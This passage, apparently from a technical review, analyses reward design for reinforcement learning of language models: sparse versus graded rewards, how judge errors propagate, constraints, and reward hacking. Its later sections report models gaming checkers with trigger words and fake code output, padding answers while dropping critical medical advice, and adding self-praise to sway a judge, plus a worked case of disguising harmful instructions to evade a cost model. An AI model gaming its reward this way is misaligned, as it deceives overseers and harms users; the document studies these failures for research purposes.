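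Requiring only helpfulness and safety seldom makes success this rare. Before training, the model used for WaltzRL resisted about 74% of attacks and answered about 74% of harmless prompts. If all prompts were equally hard, all eight responses would fail in about one group in 50,000 and succeed in 9% of groups. After training, WaltzRL resisted 96.3% of attacks. At that rate, 74% of groups would give no training signal because all eight responses would succeed. A developer training for these two goals is more likely to have too few failures than too few successes.

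Joint success can be rare on long rubrics and multi-step tasks. An agent that gets each of 50 necessary steps right 95% of the time completes the whole task only 8% of the time. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, which before training had solved 1.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3, a hard test of command-line work. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software, the model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the target tests. An all-or-nothing reward would have given such an attempt the same score as an empty file.

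They therefore set the reward to the share of requested checks that a program passed, or to zero if it broke anything that had worked before. After training on 1,700 tasks, the model solved 12.1% of Terminal-Bench 3, and its score on DeepSWE rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. They report no run with a pass-or-fail reward, so it is unknown how much partial credit contributed.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) compared different rewards in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions as search queries. Before training, they sampled eight rewrites per question and counted, for each reward, the groups in which the eight scores were not all the same. The last column of the table shows how often the top three search results included a passage with the answer after training.

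| Reward | Groups with a signal | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Stepped retrieval score | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded score and expert rubric | 44–45% | 73.6–74.0% |

Most of the groups that gave no signal under the pass-or-fail reward seem to have done so because every rewrite passed. Bansal and colleagues found that all eight rewrites failed in 18% of groups, which leaves about three-quarters in which all eight passed. The graded score gave a signal in six times as many groups and improved the result by four points, but this only matched the result without rewriting the question. Adding a rubric based on experts' judgements improved the result by about two more points while hardly increasing the number of groups with a signal, so what the reward measured mattered as well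 as how often it varied.

### Where a denser reward points

A weighted sum almost always gives some signal. If each response independently had a 70% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, all eight responses in a group would meet the same number of criteria less than once in 10,000 groups. But real responses are more alike. *MDP-GRPO* uses prompts with one to six constraints and warns that, early in training, all the responses in a group often meet exactly the same ones. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, doesn't help in those groups because none of the rewards varies.

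A summed reward also gives a stronger training signal for some criteria than for others. By Lu and Jiang's covariance rule, a criterion's covariance with the reward roughly measures how strongly a small update affects that criterion. Suppose a policy meets one criterion 50% of the time and another, independently, 2% of the time. The table shows the covariances before GRPO's normalisation.

| Reward | Push on the 50% criterion | Push on the 2% criterion |
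|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.125 | 0.0098 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.005 | 0.0098 |

In this example, the sum pushes about 13 times harder on the easier criterion than on the harder one, while the all-or-nothing reward pushes twice as hard on the harder criterion as on the easier one. Although the sum gives a denser reward, it adds nothing to the push on the harder criterion. However, the all-or-nothing signal comes in rare bursts, since 92% of groups of eight would contain no joint success.

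*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes policies that meet easy criteria instead of the one that matters, and proposes a compromise. The criteria are sorted into groups, each group earns a reward only if the response meets every criterion in it, and the rewards are added up. If ten criteria with 70% success rates form two groups of five, all eight responses score zero about 5% of the time, compared with 80% under a single all-or-nothing reward.

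### What a constraint adds

A constraint can also provide a signal when no response is acceptable, as long as the cost is graded. If four responses have costs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and the limit is 0.2, an all-or-nothing reward is zero for all of them. A reward of helpfulness − λ × cost still gives them different scores, and reducing the cost counts for more as λ rises.

If the cost is only pass or fail and every response fails, raising the multiplier λ subtracts the same amount from every reward and leaves the advantages unchanged. But λ still keeps growing, and by the time the policy finds an acceptable response, λ may be so large that helpfulness hardly counts.

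There is little evidence on constraints under sparse rewards. *MC-CPO* (2026) tested a simulated tutoring system, not a language model, in which students' measured progress per step was close to zero. Adding a bonus for progress did not change the policy, even when the bonus's weight was increased a hundredfold. The constrained method met all its limits in eight of ten runs, while the other methods met none in any run. The paper attributes this to the structure of its constraints, so the result does not isolate the effect of a multiplier.

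### Getting more from each batch

Dynamic sampling, introduced in the DAPO method, discards silent groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes it alongside GRESO, which predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them before generating responses. If responses meet each of five criteria 70% of the time, dynamic sampling needs about 1.3 groups for each one it keeps, and with ten criteria it needs about five groups. It also keeps only prompts on which the policy already succeeds sometimes, so the hardest prompts drop out of training unless the policy improves enough on related ones.

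Larger groups retain those prompts, but they require a similar amount of sampling. With ten criteria, a developer would need about 51 responses per prompt to reduce the share of groups with no successes to 23%, the same share as with five criteria and eight responses. Sampling more responses per prompt doesn't make success more common either. Sixty-four responses contain 1.8 successes on average, whether they come from one prompt or eight equally hard ones.

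*MDP-GRPO* varies the sampling temperature within a group, for example from 0.1 to 1.0, so that some responses are cautious and others more unusual. It also compares each response with both the group's mean and a fixed standard of meeting half the constraints, so a group that fails everything receives negative advantages instead of zeros. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that, with a related fixed reference, updates from all-fail groups raise the chance of at least one success in G attempts. A fixed reference discourages sampled failures, but it can't identify a better response that the policy has never produced.

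### Making success more likely

Supervised training on good examples can raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins, and small gains on individual criteria compound. Raising each of ten independent criteria from 70% to 80% would raise joint success from 2.8% to 10.7% and halve the share of groups of eight in which every response fails, from 80% to 40%. This requires a supply of good examples, and imitation doesn't always help much. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, training Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Gemini 3 Pro raised full compliance on AdvancedIF only from 29.5% to 29.7%.

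Partial credit can still help when training starts from a supervised checkpoint. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) trained two versions of a coding agent from the same supervised checkpoint, one with a rubric-based reward and the other with a pass-or-fail reward. The rubric-based version solved more issues, by 2.7 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

Developers can also start with easier prompts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs for Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The target puzzles involved finding a given sequence of colours. After basic puzzles, one version of the model practised on a similar pattern-matching task and went on to solve nearly all the target puzzles. Another practised on puzzles of similar difficulty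 that treated the colours as binary numbers, and made little progress on the target puzzles. Ordering prompts by difficulty is therefore not enough if the easier ones teach the wrong skill.

Adding criteria one at a time avoids the search for related tasks. Suppose a policy learns to meet each criterion 95% of the time before the next is added, and initially meets each new one 70% of the time. When the tenth is added, joint success is 44% (0.95⁹ × 0.7) if the policy forgets nothing, compared with 2.8% (0.7¹⁰) if all ten are introduced at once. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) built versions of each instruction with one to five constraints and trained on them in that order. Without this curriculum, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.9 to 4.0 points lower on five benchmarks. Their reward was the average over constraints, so the curriculum helped even without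 an all-or-nothing reward. The benefit might be larger with one.

### Partial credit first, strict reward later

In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) expect that denser rewards will speed up learning but may miss overall quality. This fits Li and colleagues' programming experiments, where the pass-rate reward took an early lead under GRPO that did not last. The early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues found only 97 of 3,521 training problems that one version solved and the other did not. These were split almost evenly between the two versions, so partial credit had not made a new set of problems solvable.

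*Rubrics to Tokens* also compared all-or-nothing and fractional rewards, on three models that already followed all their instructions fairly often. On AdvancedIF, the all-or-nothing reward gave higher full compliance for two models (47.3% against 46.0%, and 32.1% against 30.9%) and lower for Llama-3.2-3B (35.3% against 36.3%). On IFEval, a test with constraints that a program can check, the Llama model started at 70.6% and scored 76.2% after training with the all-or-nothing reward, but 68.2% with the fractional one. The fractional run had become unstable, which the paper attributes to the ambiguity of partial scores, though one unstable run is weak evidence for that.

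Partial credit matters more when the policy never succeeds. On the target puzzles in Manufactoria, Sun and colleagues' starting model found no complete solution in 128 attempts per puzzle. Training with the all-or-nothing reward made no progress, as the formula for silent groups predicts. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, then performance levelled off with almost no complete solutions. When they used that reward as a warm-up and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward, the rate of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising abruptly to nearly 100%.

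Li and colleagues gained nothing from a similar switch, probably because their models already solved enough problems to learn from. On a harder family of puzzles, the warm-up slightly raised the share of tests passed but never produced a complete solution. A developer watching a run stuck below 1% can't easily tell whether it will ever produce complete solutions, and has to spend computation waiting to find out.

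A more controlled form of partial credit rewards only progress made in the right order. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) broke mathematics problems into sub-questions when fewer than half of a model's eight answers were correct. The model earned credit for a sub-question only if it had also answered all the earlier ones correctly. The sub-questions were worth half the reward. The final answer was worth the other half, which the model received only if every step was right. With four sub-questions and an error on the third, a response would earn 0.25 even if its fourth answer was correct.

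Training with sub-questions raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four tests to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary GRPO. The sub-questions also gave the model a plan for solving each problem during training, so the gain does not come from the reward alone. Somebody has to write and check the sub-questions, which is easier in mathematics than for a request whose safe answer depends on judgement.

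*Replay Failures as Successes* takes a response that met only some of its constraints, deletes the unmet ones from the instruction, and trains on the result as a success. This provides a training signal from nearly any partial failure, but the developer has to choose which constraints can be deleted. If a response was helpful but unsafe, deleting the safety requirement would train the model on a harmful answer as a success.

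## How judge errors pass through each reward

The rules described so far assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. Real judges sometimes pass responses that don't meet a criterion (false accepts) and reject responses that do (false rejects). The damage from each error depends on how the developer combines the verdicts.

### Ten criteria and a 5% error rate

Suppose a judge checks ten criteria and has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each one, whether or not the response meets it. A perfect response gets an all-or-nothing reward of 1 only if the judge accepts all ten criteria, which happens 59.9% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A response that fails one criterion gets the reward if the judge misses that failure and makes no other mistake, which happens 3.2% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁹). If the reward is the average of the ten verdicts, the perfect response scores 0.95 on average and the flawed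 one 0.86.

The gap between the two responses' rewards is much larger under all-or-nothing (0.57) than under the average (0.09), but GRPO rescales rewards, so the gap matters only relative to the noise. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the perfect response's reward gives 1.16 for all-or-nothing and 1.31 for the average, which slightly favours the average. But the flawed response's all-or-nothing reward hardly varies, because it is nearly always 0. Dividing instead by the square root of the two responses' mean variance gives 1.54 and 1.31, which favours all-or-nothing. Neither rule is clearly less noisy here, so this example does not confirm what the AdvancedIF project suspected about partial credit.

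If the policy samples both responses, the all-or-nothing reward ranks the perfect one higher 58% of the time, ties them 41% of the time and reverses them 1% of the time. The average ranks them correctly more often (70%) and ties them less often (23%), but reverses them more often (7%).

The next table varies the number of criteria. The last two columns divide the gap by the standard deviation of the perfect response's reward.

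| Criteria | Perfect response passes | Response with one failure passes | All-or-nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.3% | 4.8% | 2.88 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 77.4% | 4.1% | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 3.2% | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 35.8% | 1.9% | 0.71 | 0.92 |

When the judge checks only helpfulness and safety, the two rules handle its errors about equally well. On long rubrics, the all-or-nothing rule turns a small rate of false rejects into a large one and makes false accepts rarer. For example, a response that fails three of ten criteria would pass only about once in 11,000 attempts.

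### Errors that come together

Independent errors are a strong assumption when one model judges every criterion. Suppose the judge rejects every criterion on 5% of responses, accepts every criterion on another 5%, and is otherwise correct. Each criterion still has a 5% error rate in each direction. The perfect response now gets the all-or-nothing reward 95% of the time and the response with one failure gets it 5% of the time, so the gap is 4.1 standard deviations. For the average, the gap shrinks to 0.4 standard deviations because the mistakes no longer cancel out across criteria.

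Correlated errors therefore help the all-or-nothing rule distinguish a perfect response from a near miss, but they also make very bad responses more likely to pass. A response that failed all ten criteria would almost never pass if the errors were independent, but the lenient judge passes it 5% of the time.

A judge can also misread a criterion and mark it as failed in every response to a prompt. With the average, this lowers every reward in the group by the same amount, and GRPO cancels the change when it subtracts the group's mean. The all-or-nothing rule instead gives every response a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If each of ten criteria had an independent 5% chance of being misread this way, about 40% of groups would be wasted.

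Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several patterns of error on short programming problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed, and they reversed 10% of the test results. Qwen3-8B's best validation score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 when they reversed all the results in a group together, 0.864 when they reversed all the results for a response together, and 0.854 when they reversed individual results independently. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the ranking is tentative.

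An error that reverses a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens 10% of the time, 80% of the correct update remains on average (90% minus 10%). Independent errors change the ranking within each group, and GRPO can make this worse. Eight perfect responses should produce no update. But with the ten-criterion judge and independent errors, they would all get the same all-or-nothing reward only 2% of the time. In the other 98% of groups, GRPO would turn the judge's mistakes into full-sized advantages.

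### When a noisy reward still points the right way

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and random errors. A correct response earns 1 at the true-accept rate and an incorrect one earns 1 at the false-accept rate, so the average difference between them is

J = true-accept rate − false-accept rate.

Training makes correct responses more common if J is positive and rarer if J is negative. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction. In the ten-criterion example with independent errors, J for a perfect response compared with a near miss is 0.95⁹ × 0.90, or about 0.57. Adding criteria under the same assumption shrinks J but cannot make it negative.

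The analysis assumes that the chance of a judge error depends only on whether the response is correct. It also assumes small training steps, no KL penalty and a policy that already produces some correct responses. Rad and colleagues tested the analysis by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with artificial errors added to the judgments. The starting model solved about 13% of the validation problems, and each result in the table is the average of five runs.

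| False accepts | False rejects | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results changed direction where the theory predicted. Rad and colleagues also argue that random errors only slow training and do not change where it ends, but they stopped after two passes through the data, when the gap was still open. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this claim by training two smaller Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. Sampling more responses per prompt did not close the gap. This is evidence that larger groups do not make up for a bad judge, though a longer run might still have closed the gap.

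The two projects also differ on which errors do more damage at the same J. In the table above it was false accepts, and in the school mathematics experiment it was false rejects. GRPO's normalisation may explain the difference. When J is 0.3, groups contain eight responses and 13% of responses are correct, the average advantage of a correct response over an incorrect one is 0.75 if all the errors are false rejects and 0.60 if they are all false accepts. When 87% are correct, the two figures swap. School mathematics is probably closer to the 87% case. By this reasoning, false rejects should matter less on a long rubric that the policy rarely satisfies than on a short one that it usually satisfies.

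With a KL penalty, judge errors affect where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with a fixed penalty, a noisy reward leads to a lower final success rate than a clean one. For an all-or-nothing reward without GRPO's normalisation, errors change the factor that multiplies the odds of success from exp(1/β) to exp(J/β). With β at 0.1, a policy that starts with 1% joint success would end at 99.6% with a perfect judge, but at about 75% with the ten-criterion judge if all the policy's failures were near misses. Reducing β to 0.057 would bring the final rate back to 99.6%.

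El Mansouri and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts the false-accept rate from each reward and divides the result by J. Their main experiments used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean cancels the false-accept term, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty. The correction raised accuracy on school mathematics by about 2 to 7 percentage points for two small models, but lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, might have produced a similar gain.

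Their uncorrected runs do not fit the theory well. They estimated error rates for two mathematics reward models by testing them on correct answers and on altered ones. AceMath-7B-RM had 2% false accepts and 39% false rejects (J = 0.59), and a Llama-based model had 22% and 32% (J = 0.46). Because AceMath had the higher J, training with it should have worked better. Yet Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% accuracy with AceMath, compared with 64.0% with the other model, and Qwen3-0.6B also did slightly worse with AceMath. Either the estimated rates did not hold for the policies' own answers, or the errors were not random.

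### Errors that follow a pattern

The policy can't learn anything from a random error, because no kind of response reliably triggers it. A systematic error depends on what the response contains, so training can make the responses that trigger it more common, which changes the error rate.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into a checker for sums with decimals. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which initially answered about 20% of the problems correctly and reached about 90% with an accurate checker. In one test, the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with that word and mostly still reasoned correctly, but their accuracy levelled off lower than with the accurate checker. When the accepted word was "python", the models wrote fake code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost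 to zero.

Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses containing a given phrase were more or less accurate than average before training. Common phrases tended to cause collapse if they appeared in less accurate responses, and a plateau if they appeared in more accurate ones.

The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the right one, whether above or below it. Accuracy levelled off early because almost every response soon earned the reward. When the checker accepted close answers on only one side, it made fewer false accepts at first but led to a worse final result, probably because the models learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

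Systematic false rejects did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive text that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. A policy can get around such false rejects and still give correct answers, whereas a false accept lets it earn the reward without them. But a policy could not get around a judge that rejected every answer on some subject. If a safety judge rejected all medical answers, for example, an all-or-nothing reward would teach the policy nothing about medicine.

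Egashira and colleagues largely prevented the plateaus by using the correct checker at one step in ten, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse. Accurate checks are easy in arithmetic, but for harmlessness they would probably require expert human review.

### Sums, products, gates and constraints

With graded scores, an error of 0.1 changes the reward as much as a real difference of 0.1 would. A weighted sum multiplies the error by the weight, so overrating safety by 0.3 with a weight of 0.2 adds 0.06 to any answer's reward. If the judge overrates every response to a prompt equally, GRPO removes the error.

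A product reward multiplies any error in the safety score by the answer's helpfulness. Overrating safety by 0.3 raises the reward for the full instructions on defeating a phone's lock from 0 to 0.3, three times what the hard refusal earns. Underrating the refusal's safety by 0.3 lowers its reward by only 0.03. The product is most sensitive to safety errors on the most useful answers, including the most useful harmful ones. A sum of logarithms is especially sensitive to errors near zero, where mistaking a safety score of 0.01 for 0.02 changes the reward as much as mistaking 0.5 for 1. A small error changes the minimum by its full amount if it is in the lower score and not at all if it is in the higher one.

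A gate magnifies judge errors near its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the errors in the judge's safety scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The safe overview, with a true score of 0.9, loses its whole reward 16% of the time. The guide with the risky passage, at 0.4, passes only about once in 30,000 attempts. Answers with true scores of 0.79 and 0.81 pass 46% and 54% of the time, so the gate barely separates them. On average, random error turns the gate's sharp step into a slope, and some developers choose a slope deliberately.

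A constant bias in the cost model has no effect under a weighted sum, but it changes how strict a constraint is. If the model underrates every response's cost by 0.1, the true average cost can exceed the limit by 0.1. In the phone example, where the limit is 0.2, the best policy would then give the risky guide 40% of the time instead of 20%.

Unbiased random errors mostly average out when the limit is on average cost. They don't average out under the rectified penalty, which counts only costs above zero. If a safe response has a true cost of −0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the response adds about 0.2 to the measured violation on average. The multiplier in that method never falls, so these errors would keep raising it even for a perfectly safe policy.

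False rejects cause a similar problem when the limit applies to the share of responses that break a rule. The judge reports

true share × (1 − false-accept rate) + (1 − true share) × false-reject rate.

If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable responses, a policy that never breaks the rule appears to break it 5% of the time. The policy then cannot meet a limit of 1%, and the multiplier will rise until helpfulness hardly counts. A developer who wants a strict limit needs a judge whose false-reject rate is well below that limit, or needs to correct the measured violation rate before comparing it with the limit.

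### How accurate judges are

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares safety classifiers by F1 score on seven sets of English responses. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are unsafe with the share of unsafe responses that the classifier flags. The table gives the average over the seven sets and the results on two of them.

| Classifier | Average F1 | Safe RLHF responses | XSTest responses |
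|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-27B | 65.9 | 52.6 | 83.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.5 | 42.5 | 88.9 |
| WildGuard | 79.9 | 64.2 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 83.7 | 69.8 | 92.7 |

These figures date from 2025. The average for Qwen3Guard is somewhat inflated because the Qwen Team used whichever of its two settings, strict or loose, did better on each dataset. Every classifier did much worse on the Safe RLHF responses than on XSTest. Part of that gap may arise because the datasets follow different policies on what counts as "unsafe". If the classifier's policy differs from the developer's, the disagreement still acts as a systematic error in training.

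An F1 score does not give the two error rates separately. If half the responses were unsafe and precision and recall were both 80%, the classifier would accept 20% of unsafe responses and reject 20% of safe ones. Its J would be 0.6 for a single criterion, about the same as for the whole ten-criterion rubric with 5% error rates on each criterion.

Rubric judges also struggle with difficult cases. *RubricEval* (2026) tested judges' verdicts on single criteria with 3,486 examples. GPT-4o, an older model that many benchmarks have used as a judge, scored 56% on the harder subset. Judges did better when they considered one criterion at a time instead of the whole checklist, and when they reasoned explicitly before deciding.

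A policy trained with a more accurate judge performs better. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests, but a 4-billion-parameter judge gave only 0.704. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, so the smaller one mainly erred by accepting incorrect results. The policy trained with the smaller judge improved early and then declined, while the scores that judge gave it kept rising.

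A judge can be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters. Repeating a judgement therefore helps measure random error but cannot reveal a stable bias.

### Combining judges and weighting verdicts

If three judges each err independently 5% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong 0.7% of the time. A perfect response would then pass all ten criteria 93% of the time, up from 60% with one judge. If two of the three always make the same mistakes, they outvote the third, and the majority's error rate stays at 5%. Requiring all three to accept would nearly eliminate false accepts if their errors are independent, but a perfect response would pass all ten criteria only 21% of the time.

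A panel therefore helps more when its members make different mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a finding that a panel of small judges from different model families can match human raters better than one large judge. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a cheaper type of judge was wrong in the same places as language models, so adding one to a panel would help less.

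Better instructions may make a panel unnecessary. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small judges with a detailed rubric gave exam answers the same scores that far more expensive judges did, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, the judges' scores diverged. Nearly all the benefit came from including the official answer, and borderline safety requests have no official answer.

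Developers can also give more weight to the verdicts that reveal more. Shan and Shao list methods that adjust weights for correlations between criteria or for confidence in the verdicts. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing and call the result Rubric Response Theory (RRT). It treats each criterion like an exam question:

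probability of passing = Φ(discrimination × (quality − difficulty)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the response's most likely quality, given all its verdicts and a starting assumption about how quality varies. A criterion that a judge decides almost at random has low discrimination, so it has little effect on the reward.

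Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The judge's repeated verdicts differed from the consensus only 1.27% of the time. Across four datasets, RRT raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over a weighted sum. With two other models, RRT made almost no difference (−0.2 and +0.1 points). They did only one training run per setting.

They also corrupted verdicts artificially and measured how well each reward preserved the original advantages. RRT did better when the errors affected only some criteria, while the plain score did slightly better when the errors affected all criteria equally or when the judge's leniency varied with response length. RRT assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. This was roughly true, since quality explained 73–85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and most of the rest came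 from similarly worded criteria.

The method suits helpfulness and harmlessness less well. It assumes that a better response is more likely to pass every criterion, but a more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often less likely to pass the safety criterion. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several measures of quality.

RRT can also save money by judging only the most informative criteria. With half the criteria judged, it came within 0.1 points of a weighted sum that used all of them. But a safety criterion that nearly every response passes provides little information about quality, so RRT would tend to skip it, even though a rare failure on that criterion may matter more than all the others.

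## Reward hacking under each reward

A policy hacks its reward when it raises the measured score without doing what the developer wanted. Systematic errors by the judge make this possible. It can also happen when every verdict is correct, if the rule for combining the verdicts favours the wrong response. The easiest hack depends on that rule.

### Weighted sums: collecting easy points

Under a weighted sum, a policy can fail on one goal and make up the loss on another. A raw reward-model score has no upper limit, so enough extra helpfulness can outweigh any fixed penalty for harm. Rubric scores are capped, but a rubric may contain many easy criteria and only one that matters, so a policy can fail that one and still score well.

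*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. They then scored its responses for coverage, using detailed criteria for each case like those in training, and for appropriateness, using criteria written by doctors and held out of training, such as whether the response clearly states an emergency referral. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same outside judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave both scores, so the gap comes from the criteria, not the judge.

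After training, the model wrote about four times as much. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

The researchers saw the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each edit changed three rewards. The first was the weighted sum. The second sorted the same criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The third, called protocol-level rubrics, rewrote each group as one phase of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out an emergency. It also added a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if the answer does something such as delaying urgent care.

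| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Protocol-level rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, so changes smaller than that mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer could score higher after losing its most important advice and gaining one extra medical term. Grouping removed the reward for the extra term but still hardly penalised the missing advice, perhaps because the answers had usually already failed the group containing that advice.

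Grouping shifts the incentive towards the hardest criterion, as a full all-or-nothing reward does. Suppose a group has five criteria, and a policy meets the critical one 10% of the time and each of the others 70% of the time, independently. A small improvement on the critical criterion then raises the expected reward seven times as much as the same improvement on an easy one, whereas under a weighted sum with equal weights both raise it by the same amount.

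The next table shows what happened after training with different rewards, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Grouped criteria | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
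| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level, partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Protocol-level, a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, while shorter answers and new weights did not help. Strict conjunction was not essential, since giving partial credit within each group or asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well. In all of these versions, no criterion earns a reward by itself. The single-group version is an all-or-nothing reward, and the model trained with it still ended 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness.

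Comparison with the untrained model makes the trained models look better in one respect, because the untrained model's cautious answers met few of the detailed criteria. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had found a similar reversal and blamed the content of the rubrics. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with a strong judge, three frontier models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained version was more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Criteria that reward a response for containing something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and those that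 penalise errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%.

The two explanations are compatible. Grouping can stop a policy from making up for a missed criterion, but no rule can penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Failure clauses are meant to cover such faults. Removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

### Constraints: harm that the cost model misses

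A policy trained under a constraint gains reward by using all the harm the constraint allows. When Du and colleagues loosened their cost limit, the helpfulness score rose and the harmlessness score fell. This is how a constraint should work if the cost model is accurate, but it becomes a problem if the policy can cause harm that the cost model doesn't detect.

Suppose the cost model misses the risky passage in the phone-unlocking guide when the policy words it as a warning about thieves. The guide's measured cost falls from 0.6 to 0.1, but its true cost is unchanged. With the average cost limited to 0.2, the best policy now gives the disguised guide 89% of the time and uses the remaining allowance to give full instructions for defeating any phone's lock the other 11%. The average measured cost is 0.2, but the average true cost is 0.64. The multiplier also falls, from 0.6 to 0.11, because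 the policy appears safer. A fixed weight would have kept the same penalty on harm that the cost model could still detect.

This is a calculation, not an observed case. The constrained experiments on language models described earlier did not check whether harm had shifted into forms the cost model fails to detect. Such a shift is possible, though, because learned cost models make mistakes.

### All-or-nothing: one style that passes every check

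With an all-or-nothing reward, a policy can't make up for a failed criterion, so it has to get the judge to pass its answer on every one. It can do this by doing the minimum the judge will accept on each criterion, or by finding a style of answer that the judge passes regardless of content.

He et al. saw the second kind early in the AdvancedIF project, when their model began adding claims like "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers. One version, asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met. Another, asked for a party invitation with only five exclamation marks, kept rewriting the invitation and recounting the exclamation marks. The judge checked all the criteria in a single call, so one such remark could influence every verdict.

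To fix this, they fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 score for agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric, requiring the answer to be complete and free of oddities such as long self-evaluations. They report that the added criteria solved the problem, but they support this with worked examples rather than a count of how often the problem occurred.

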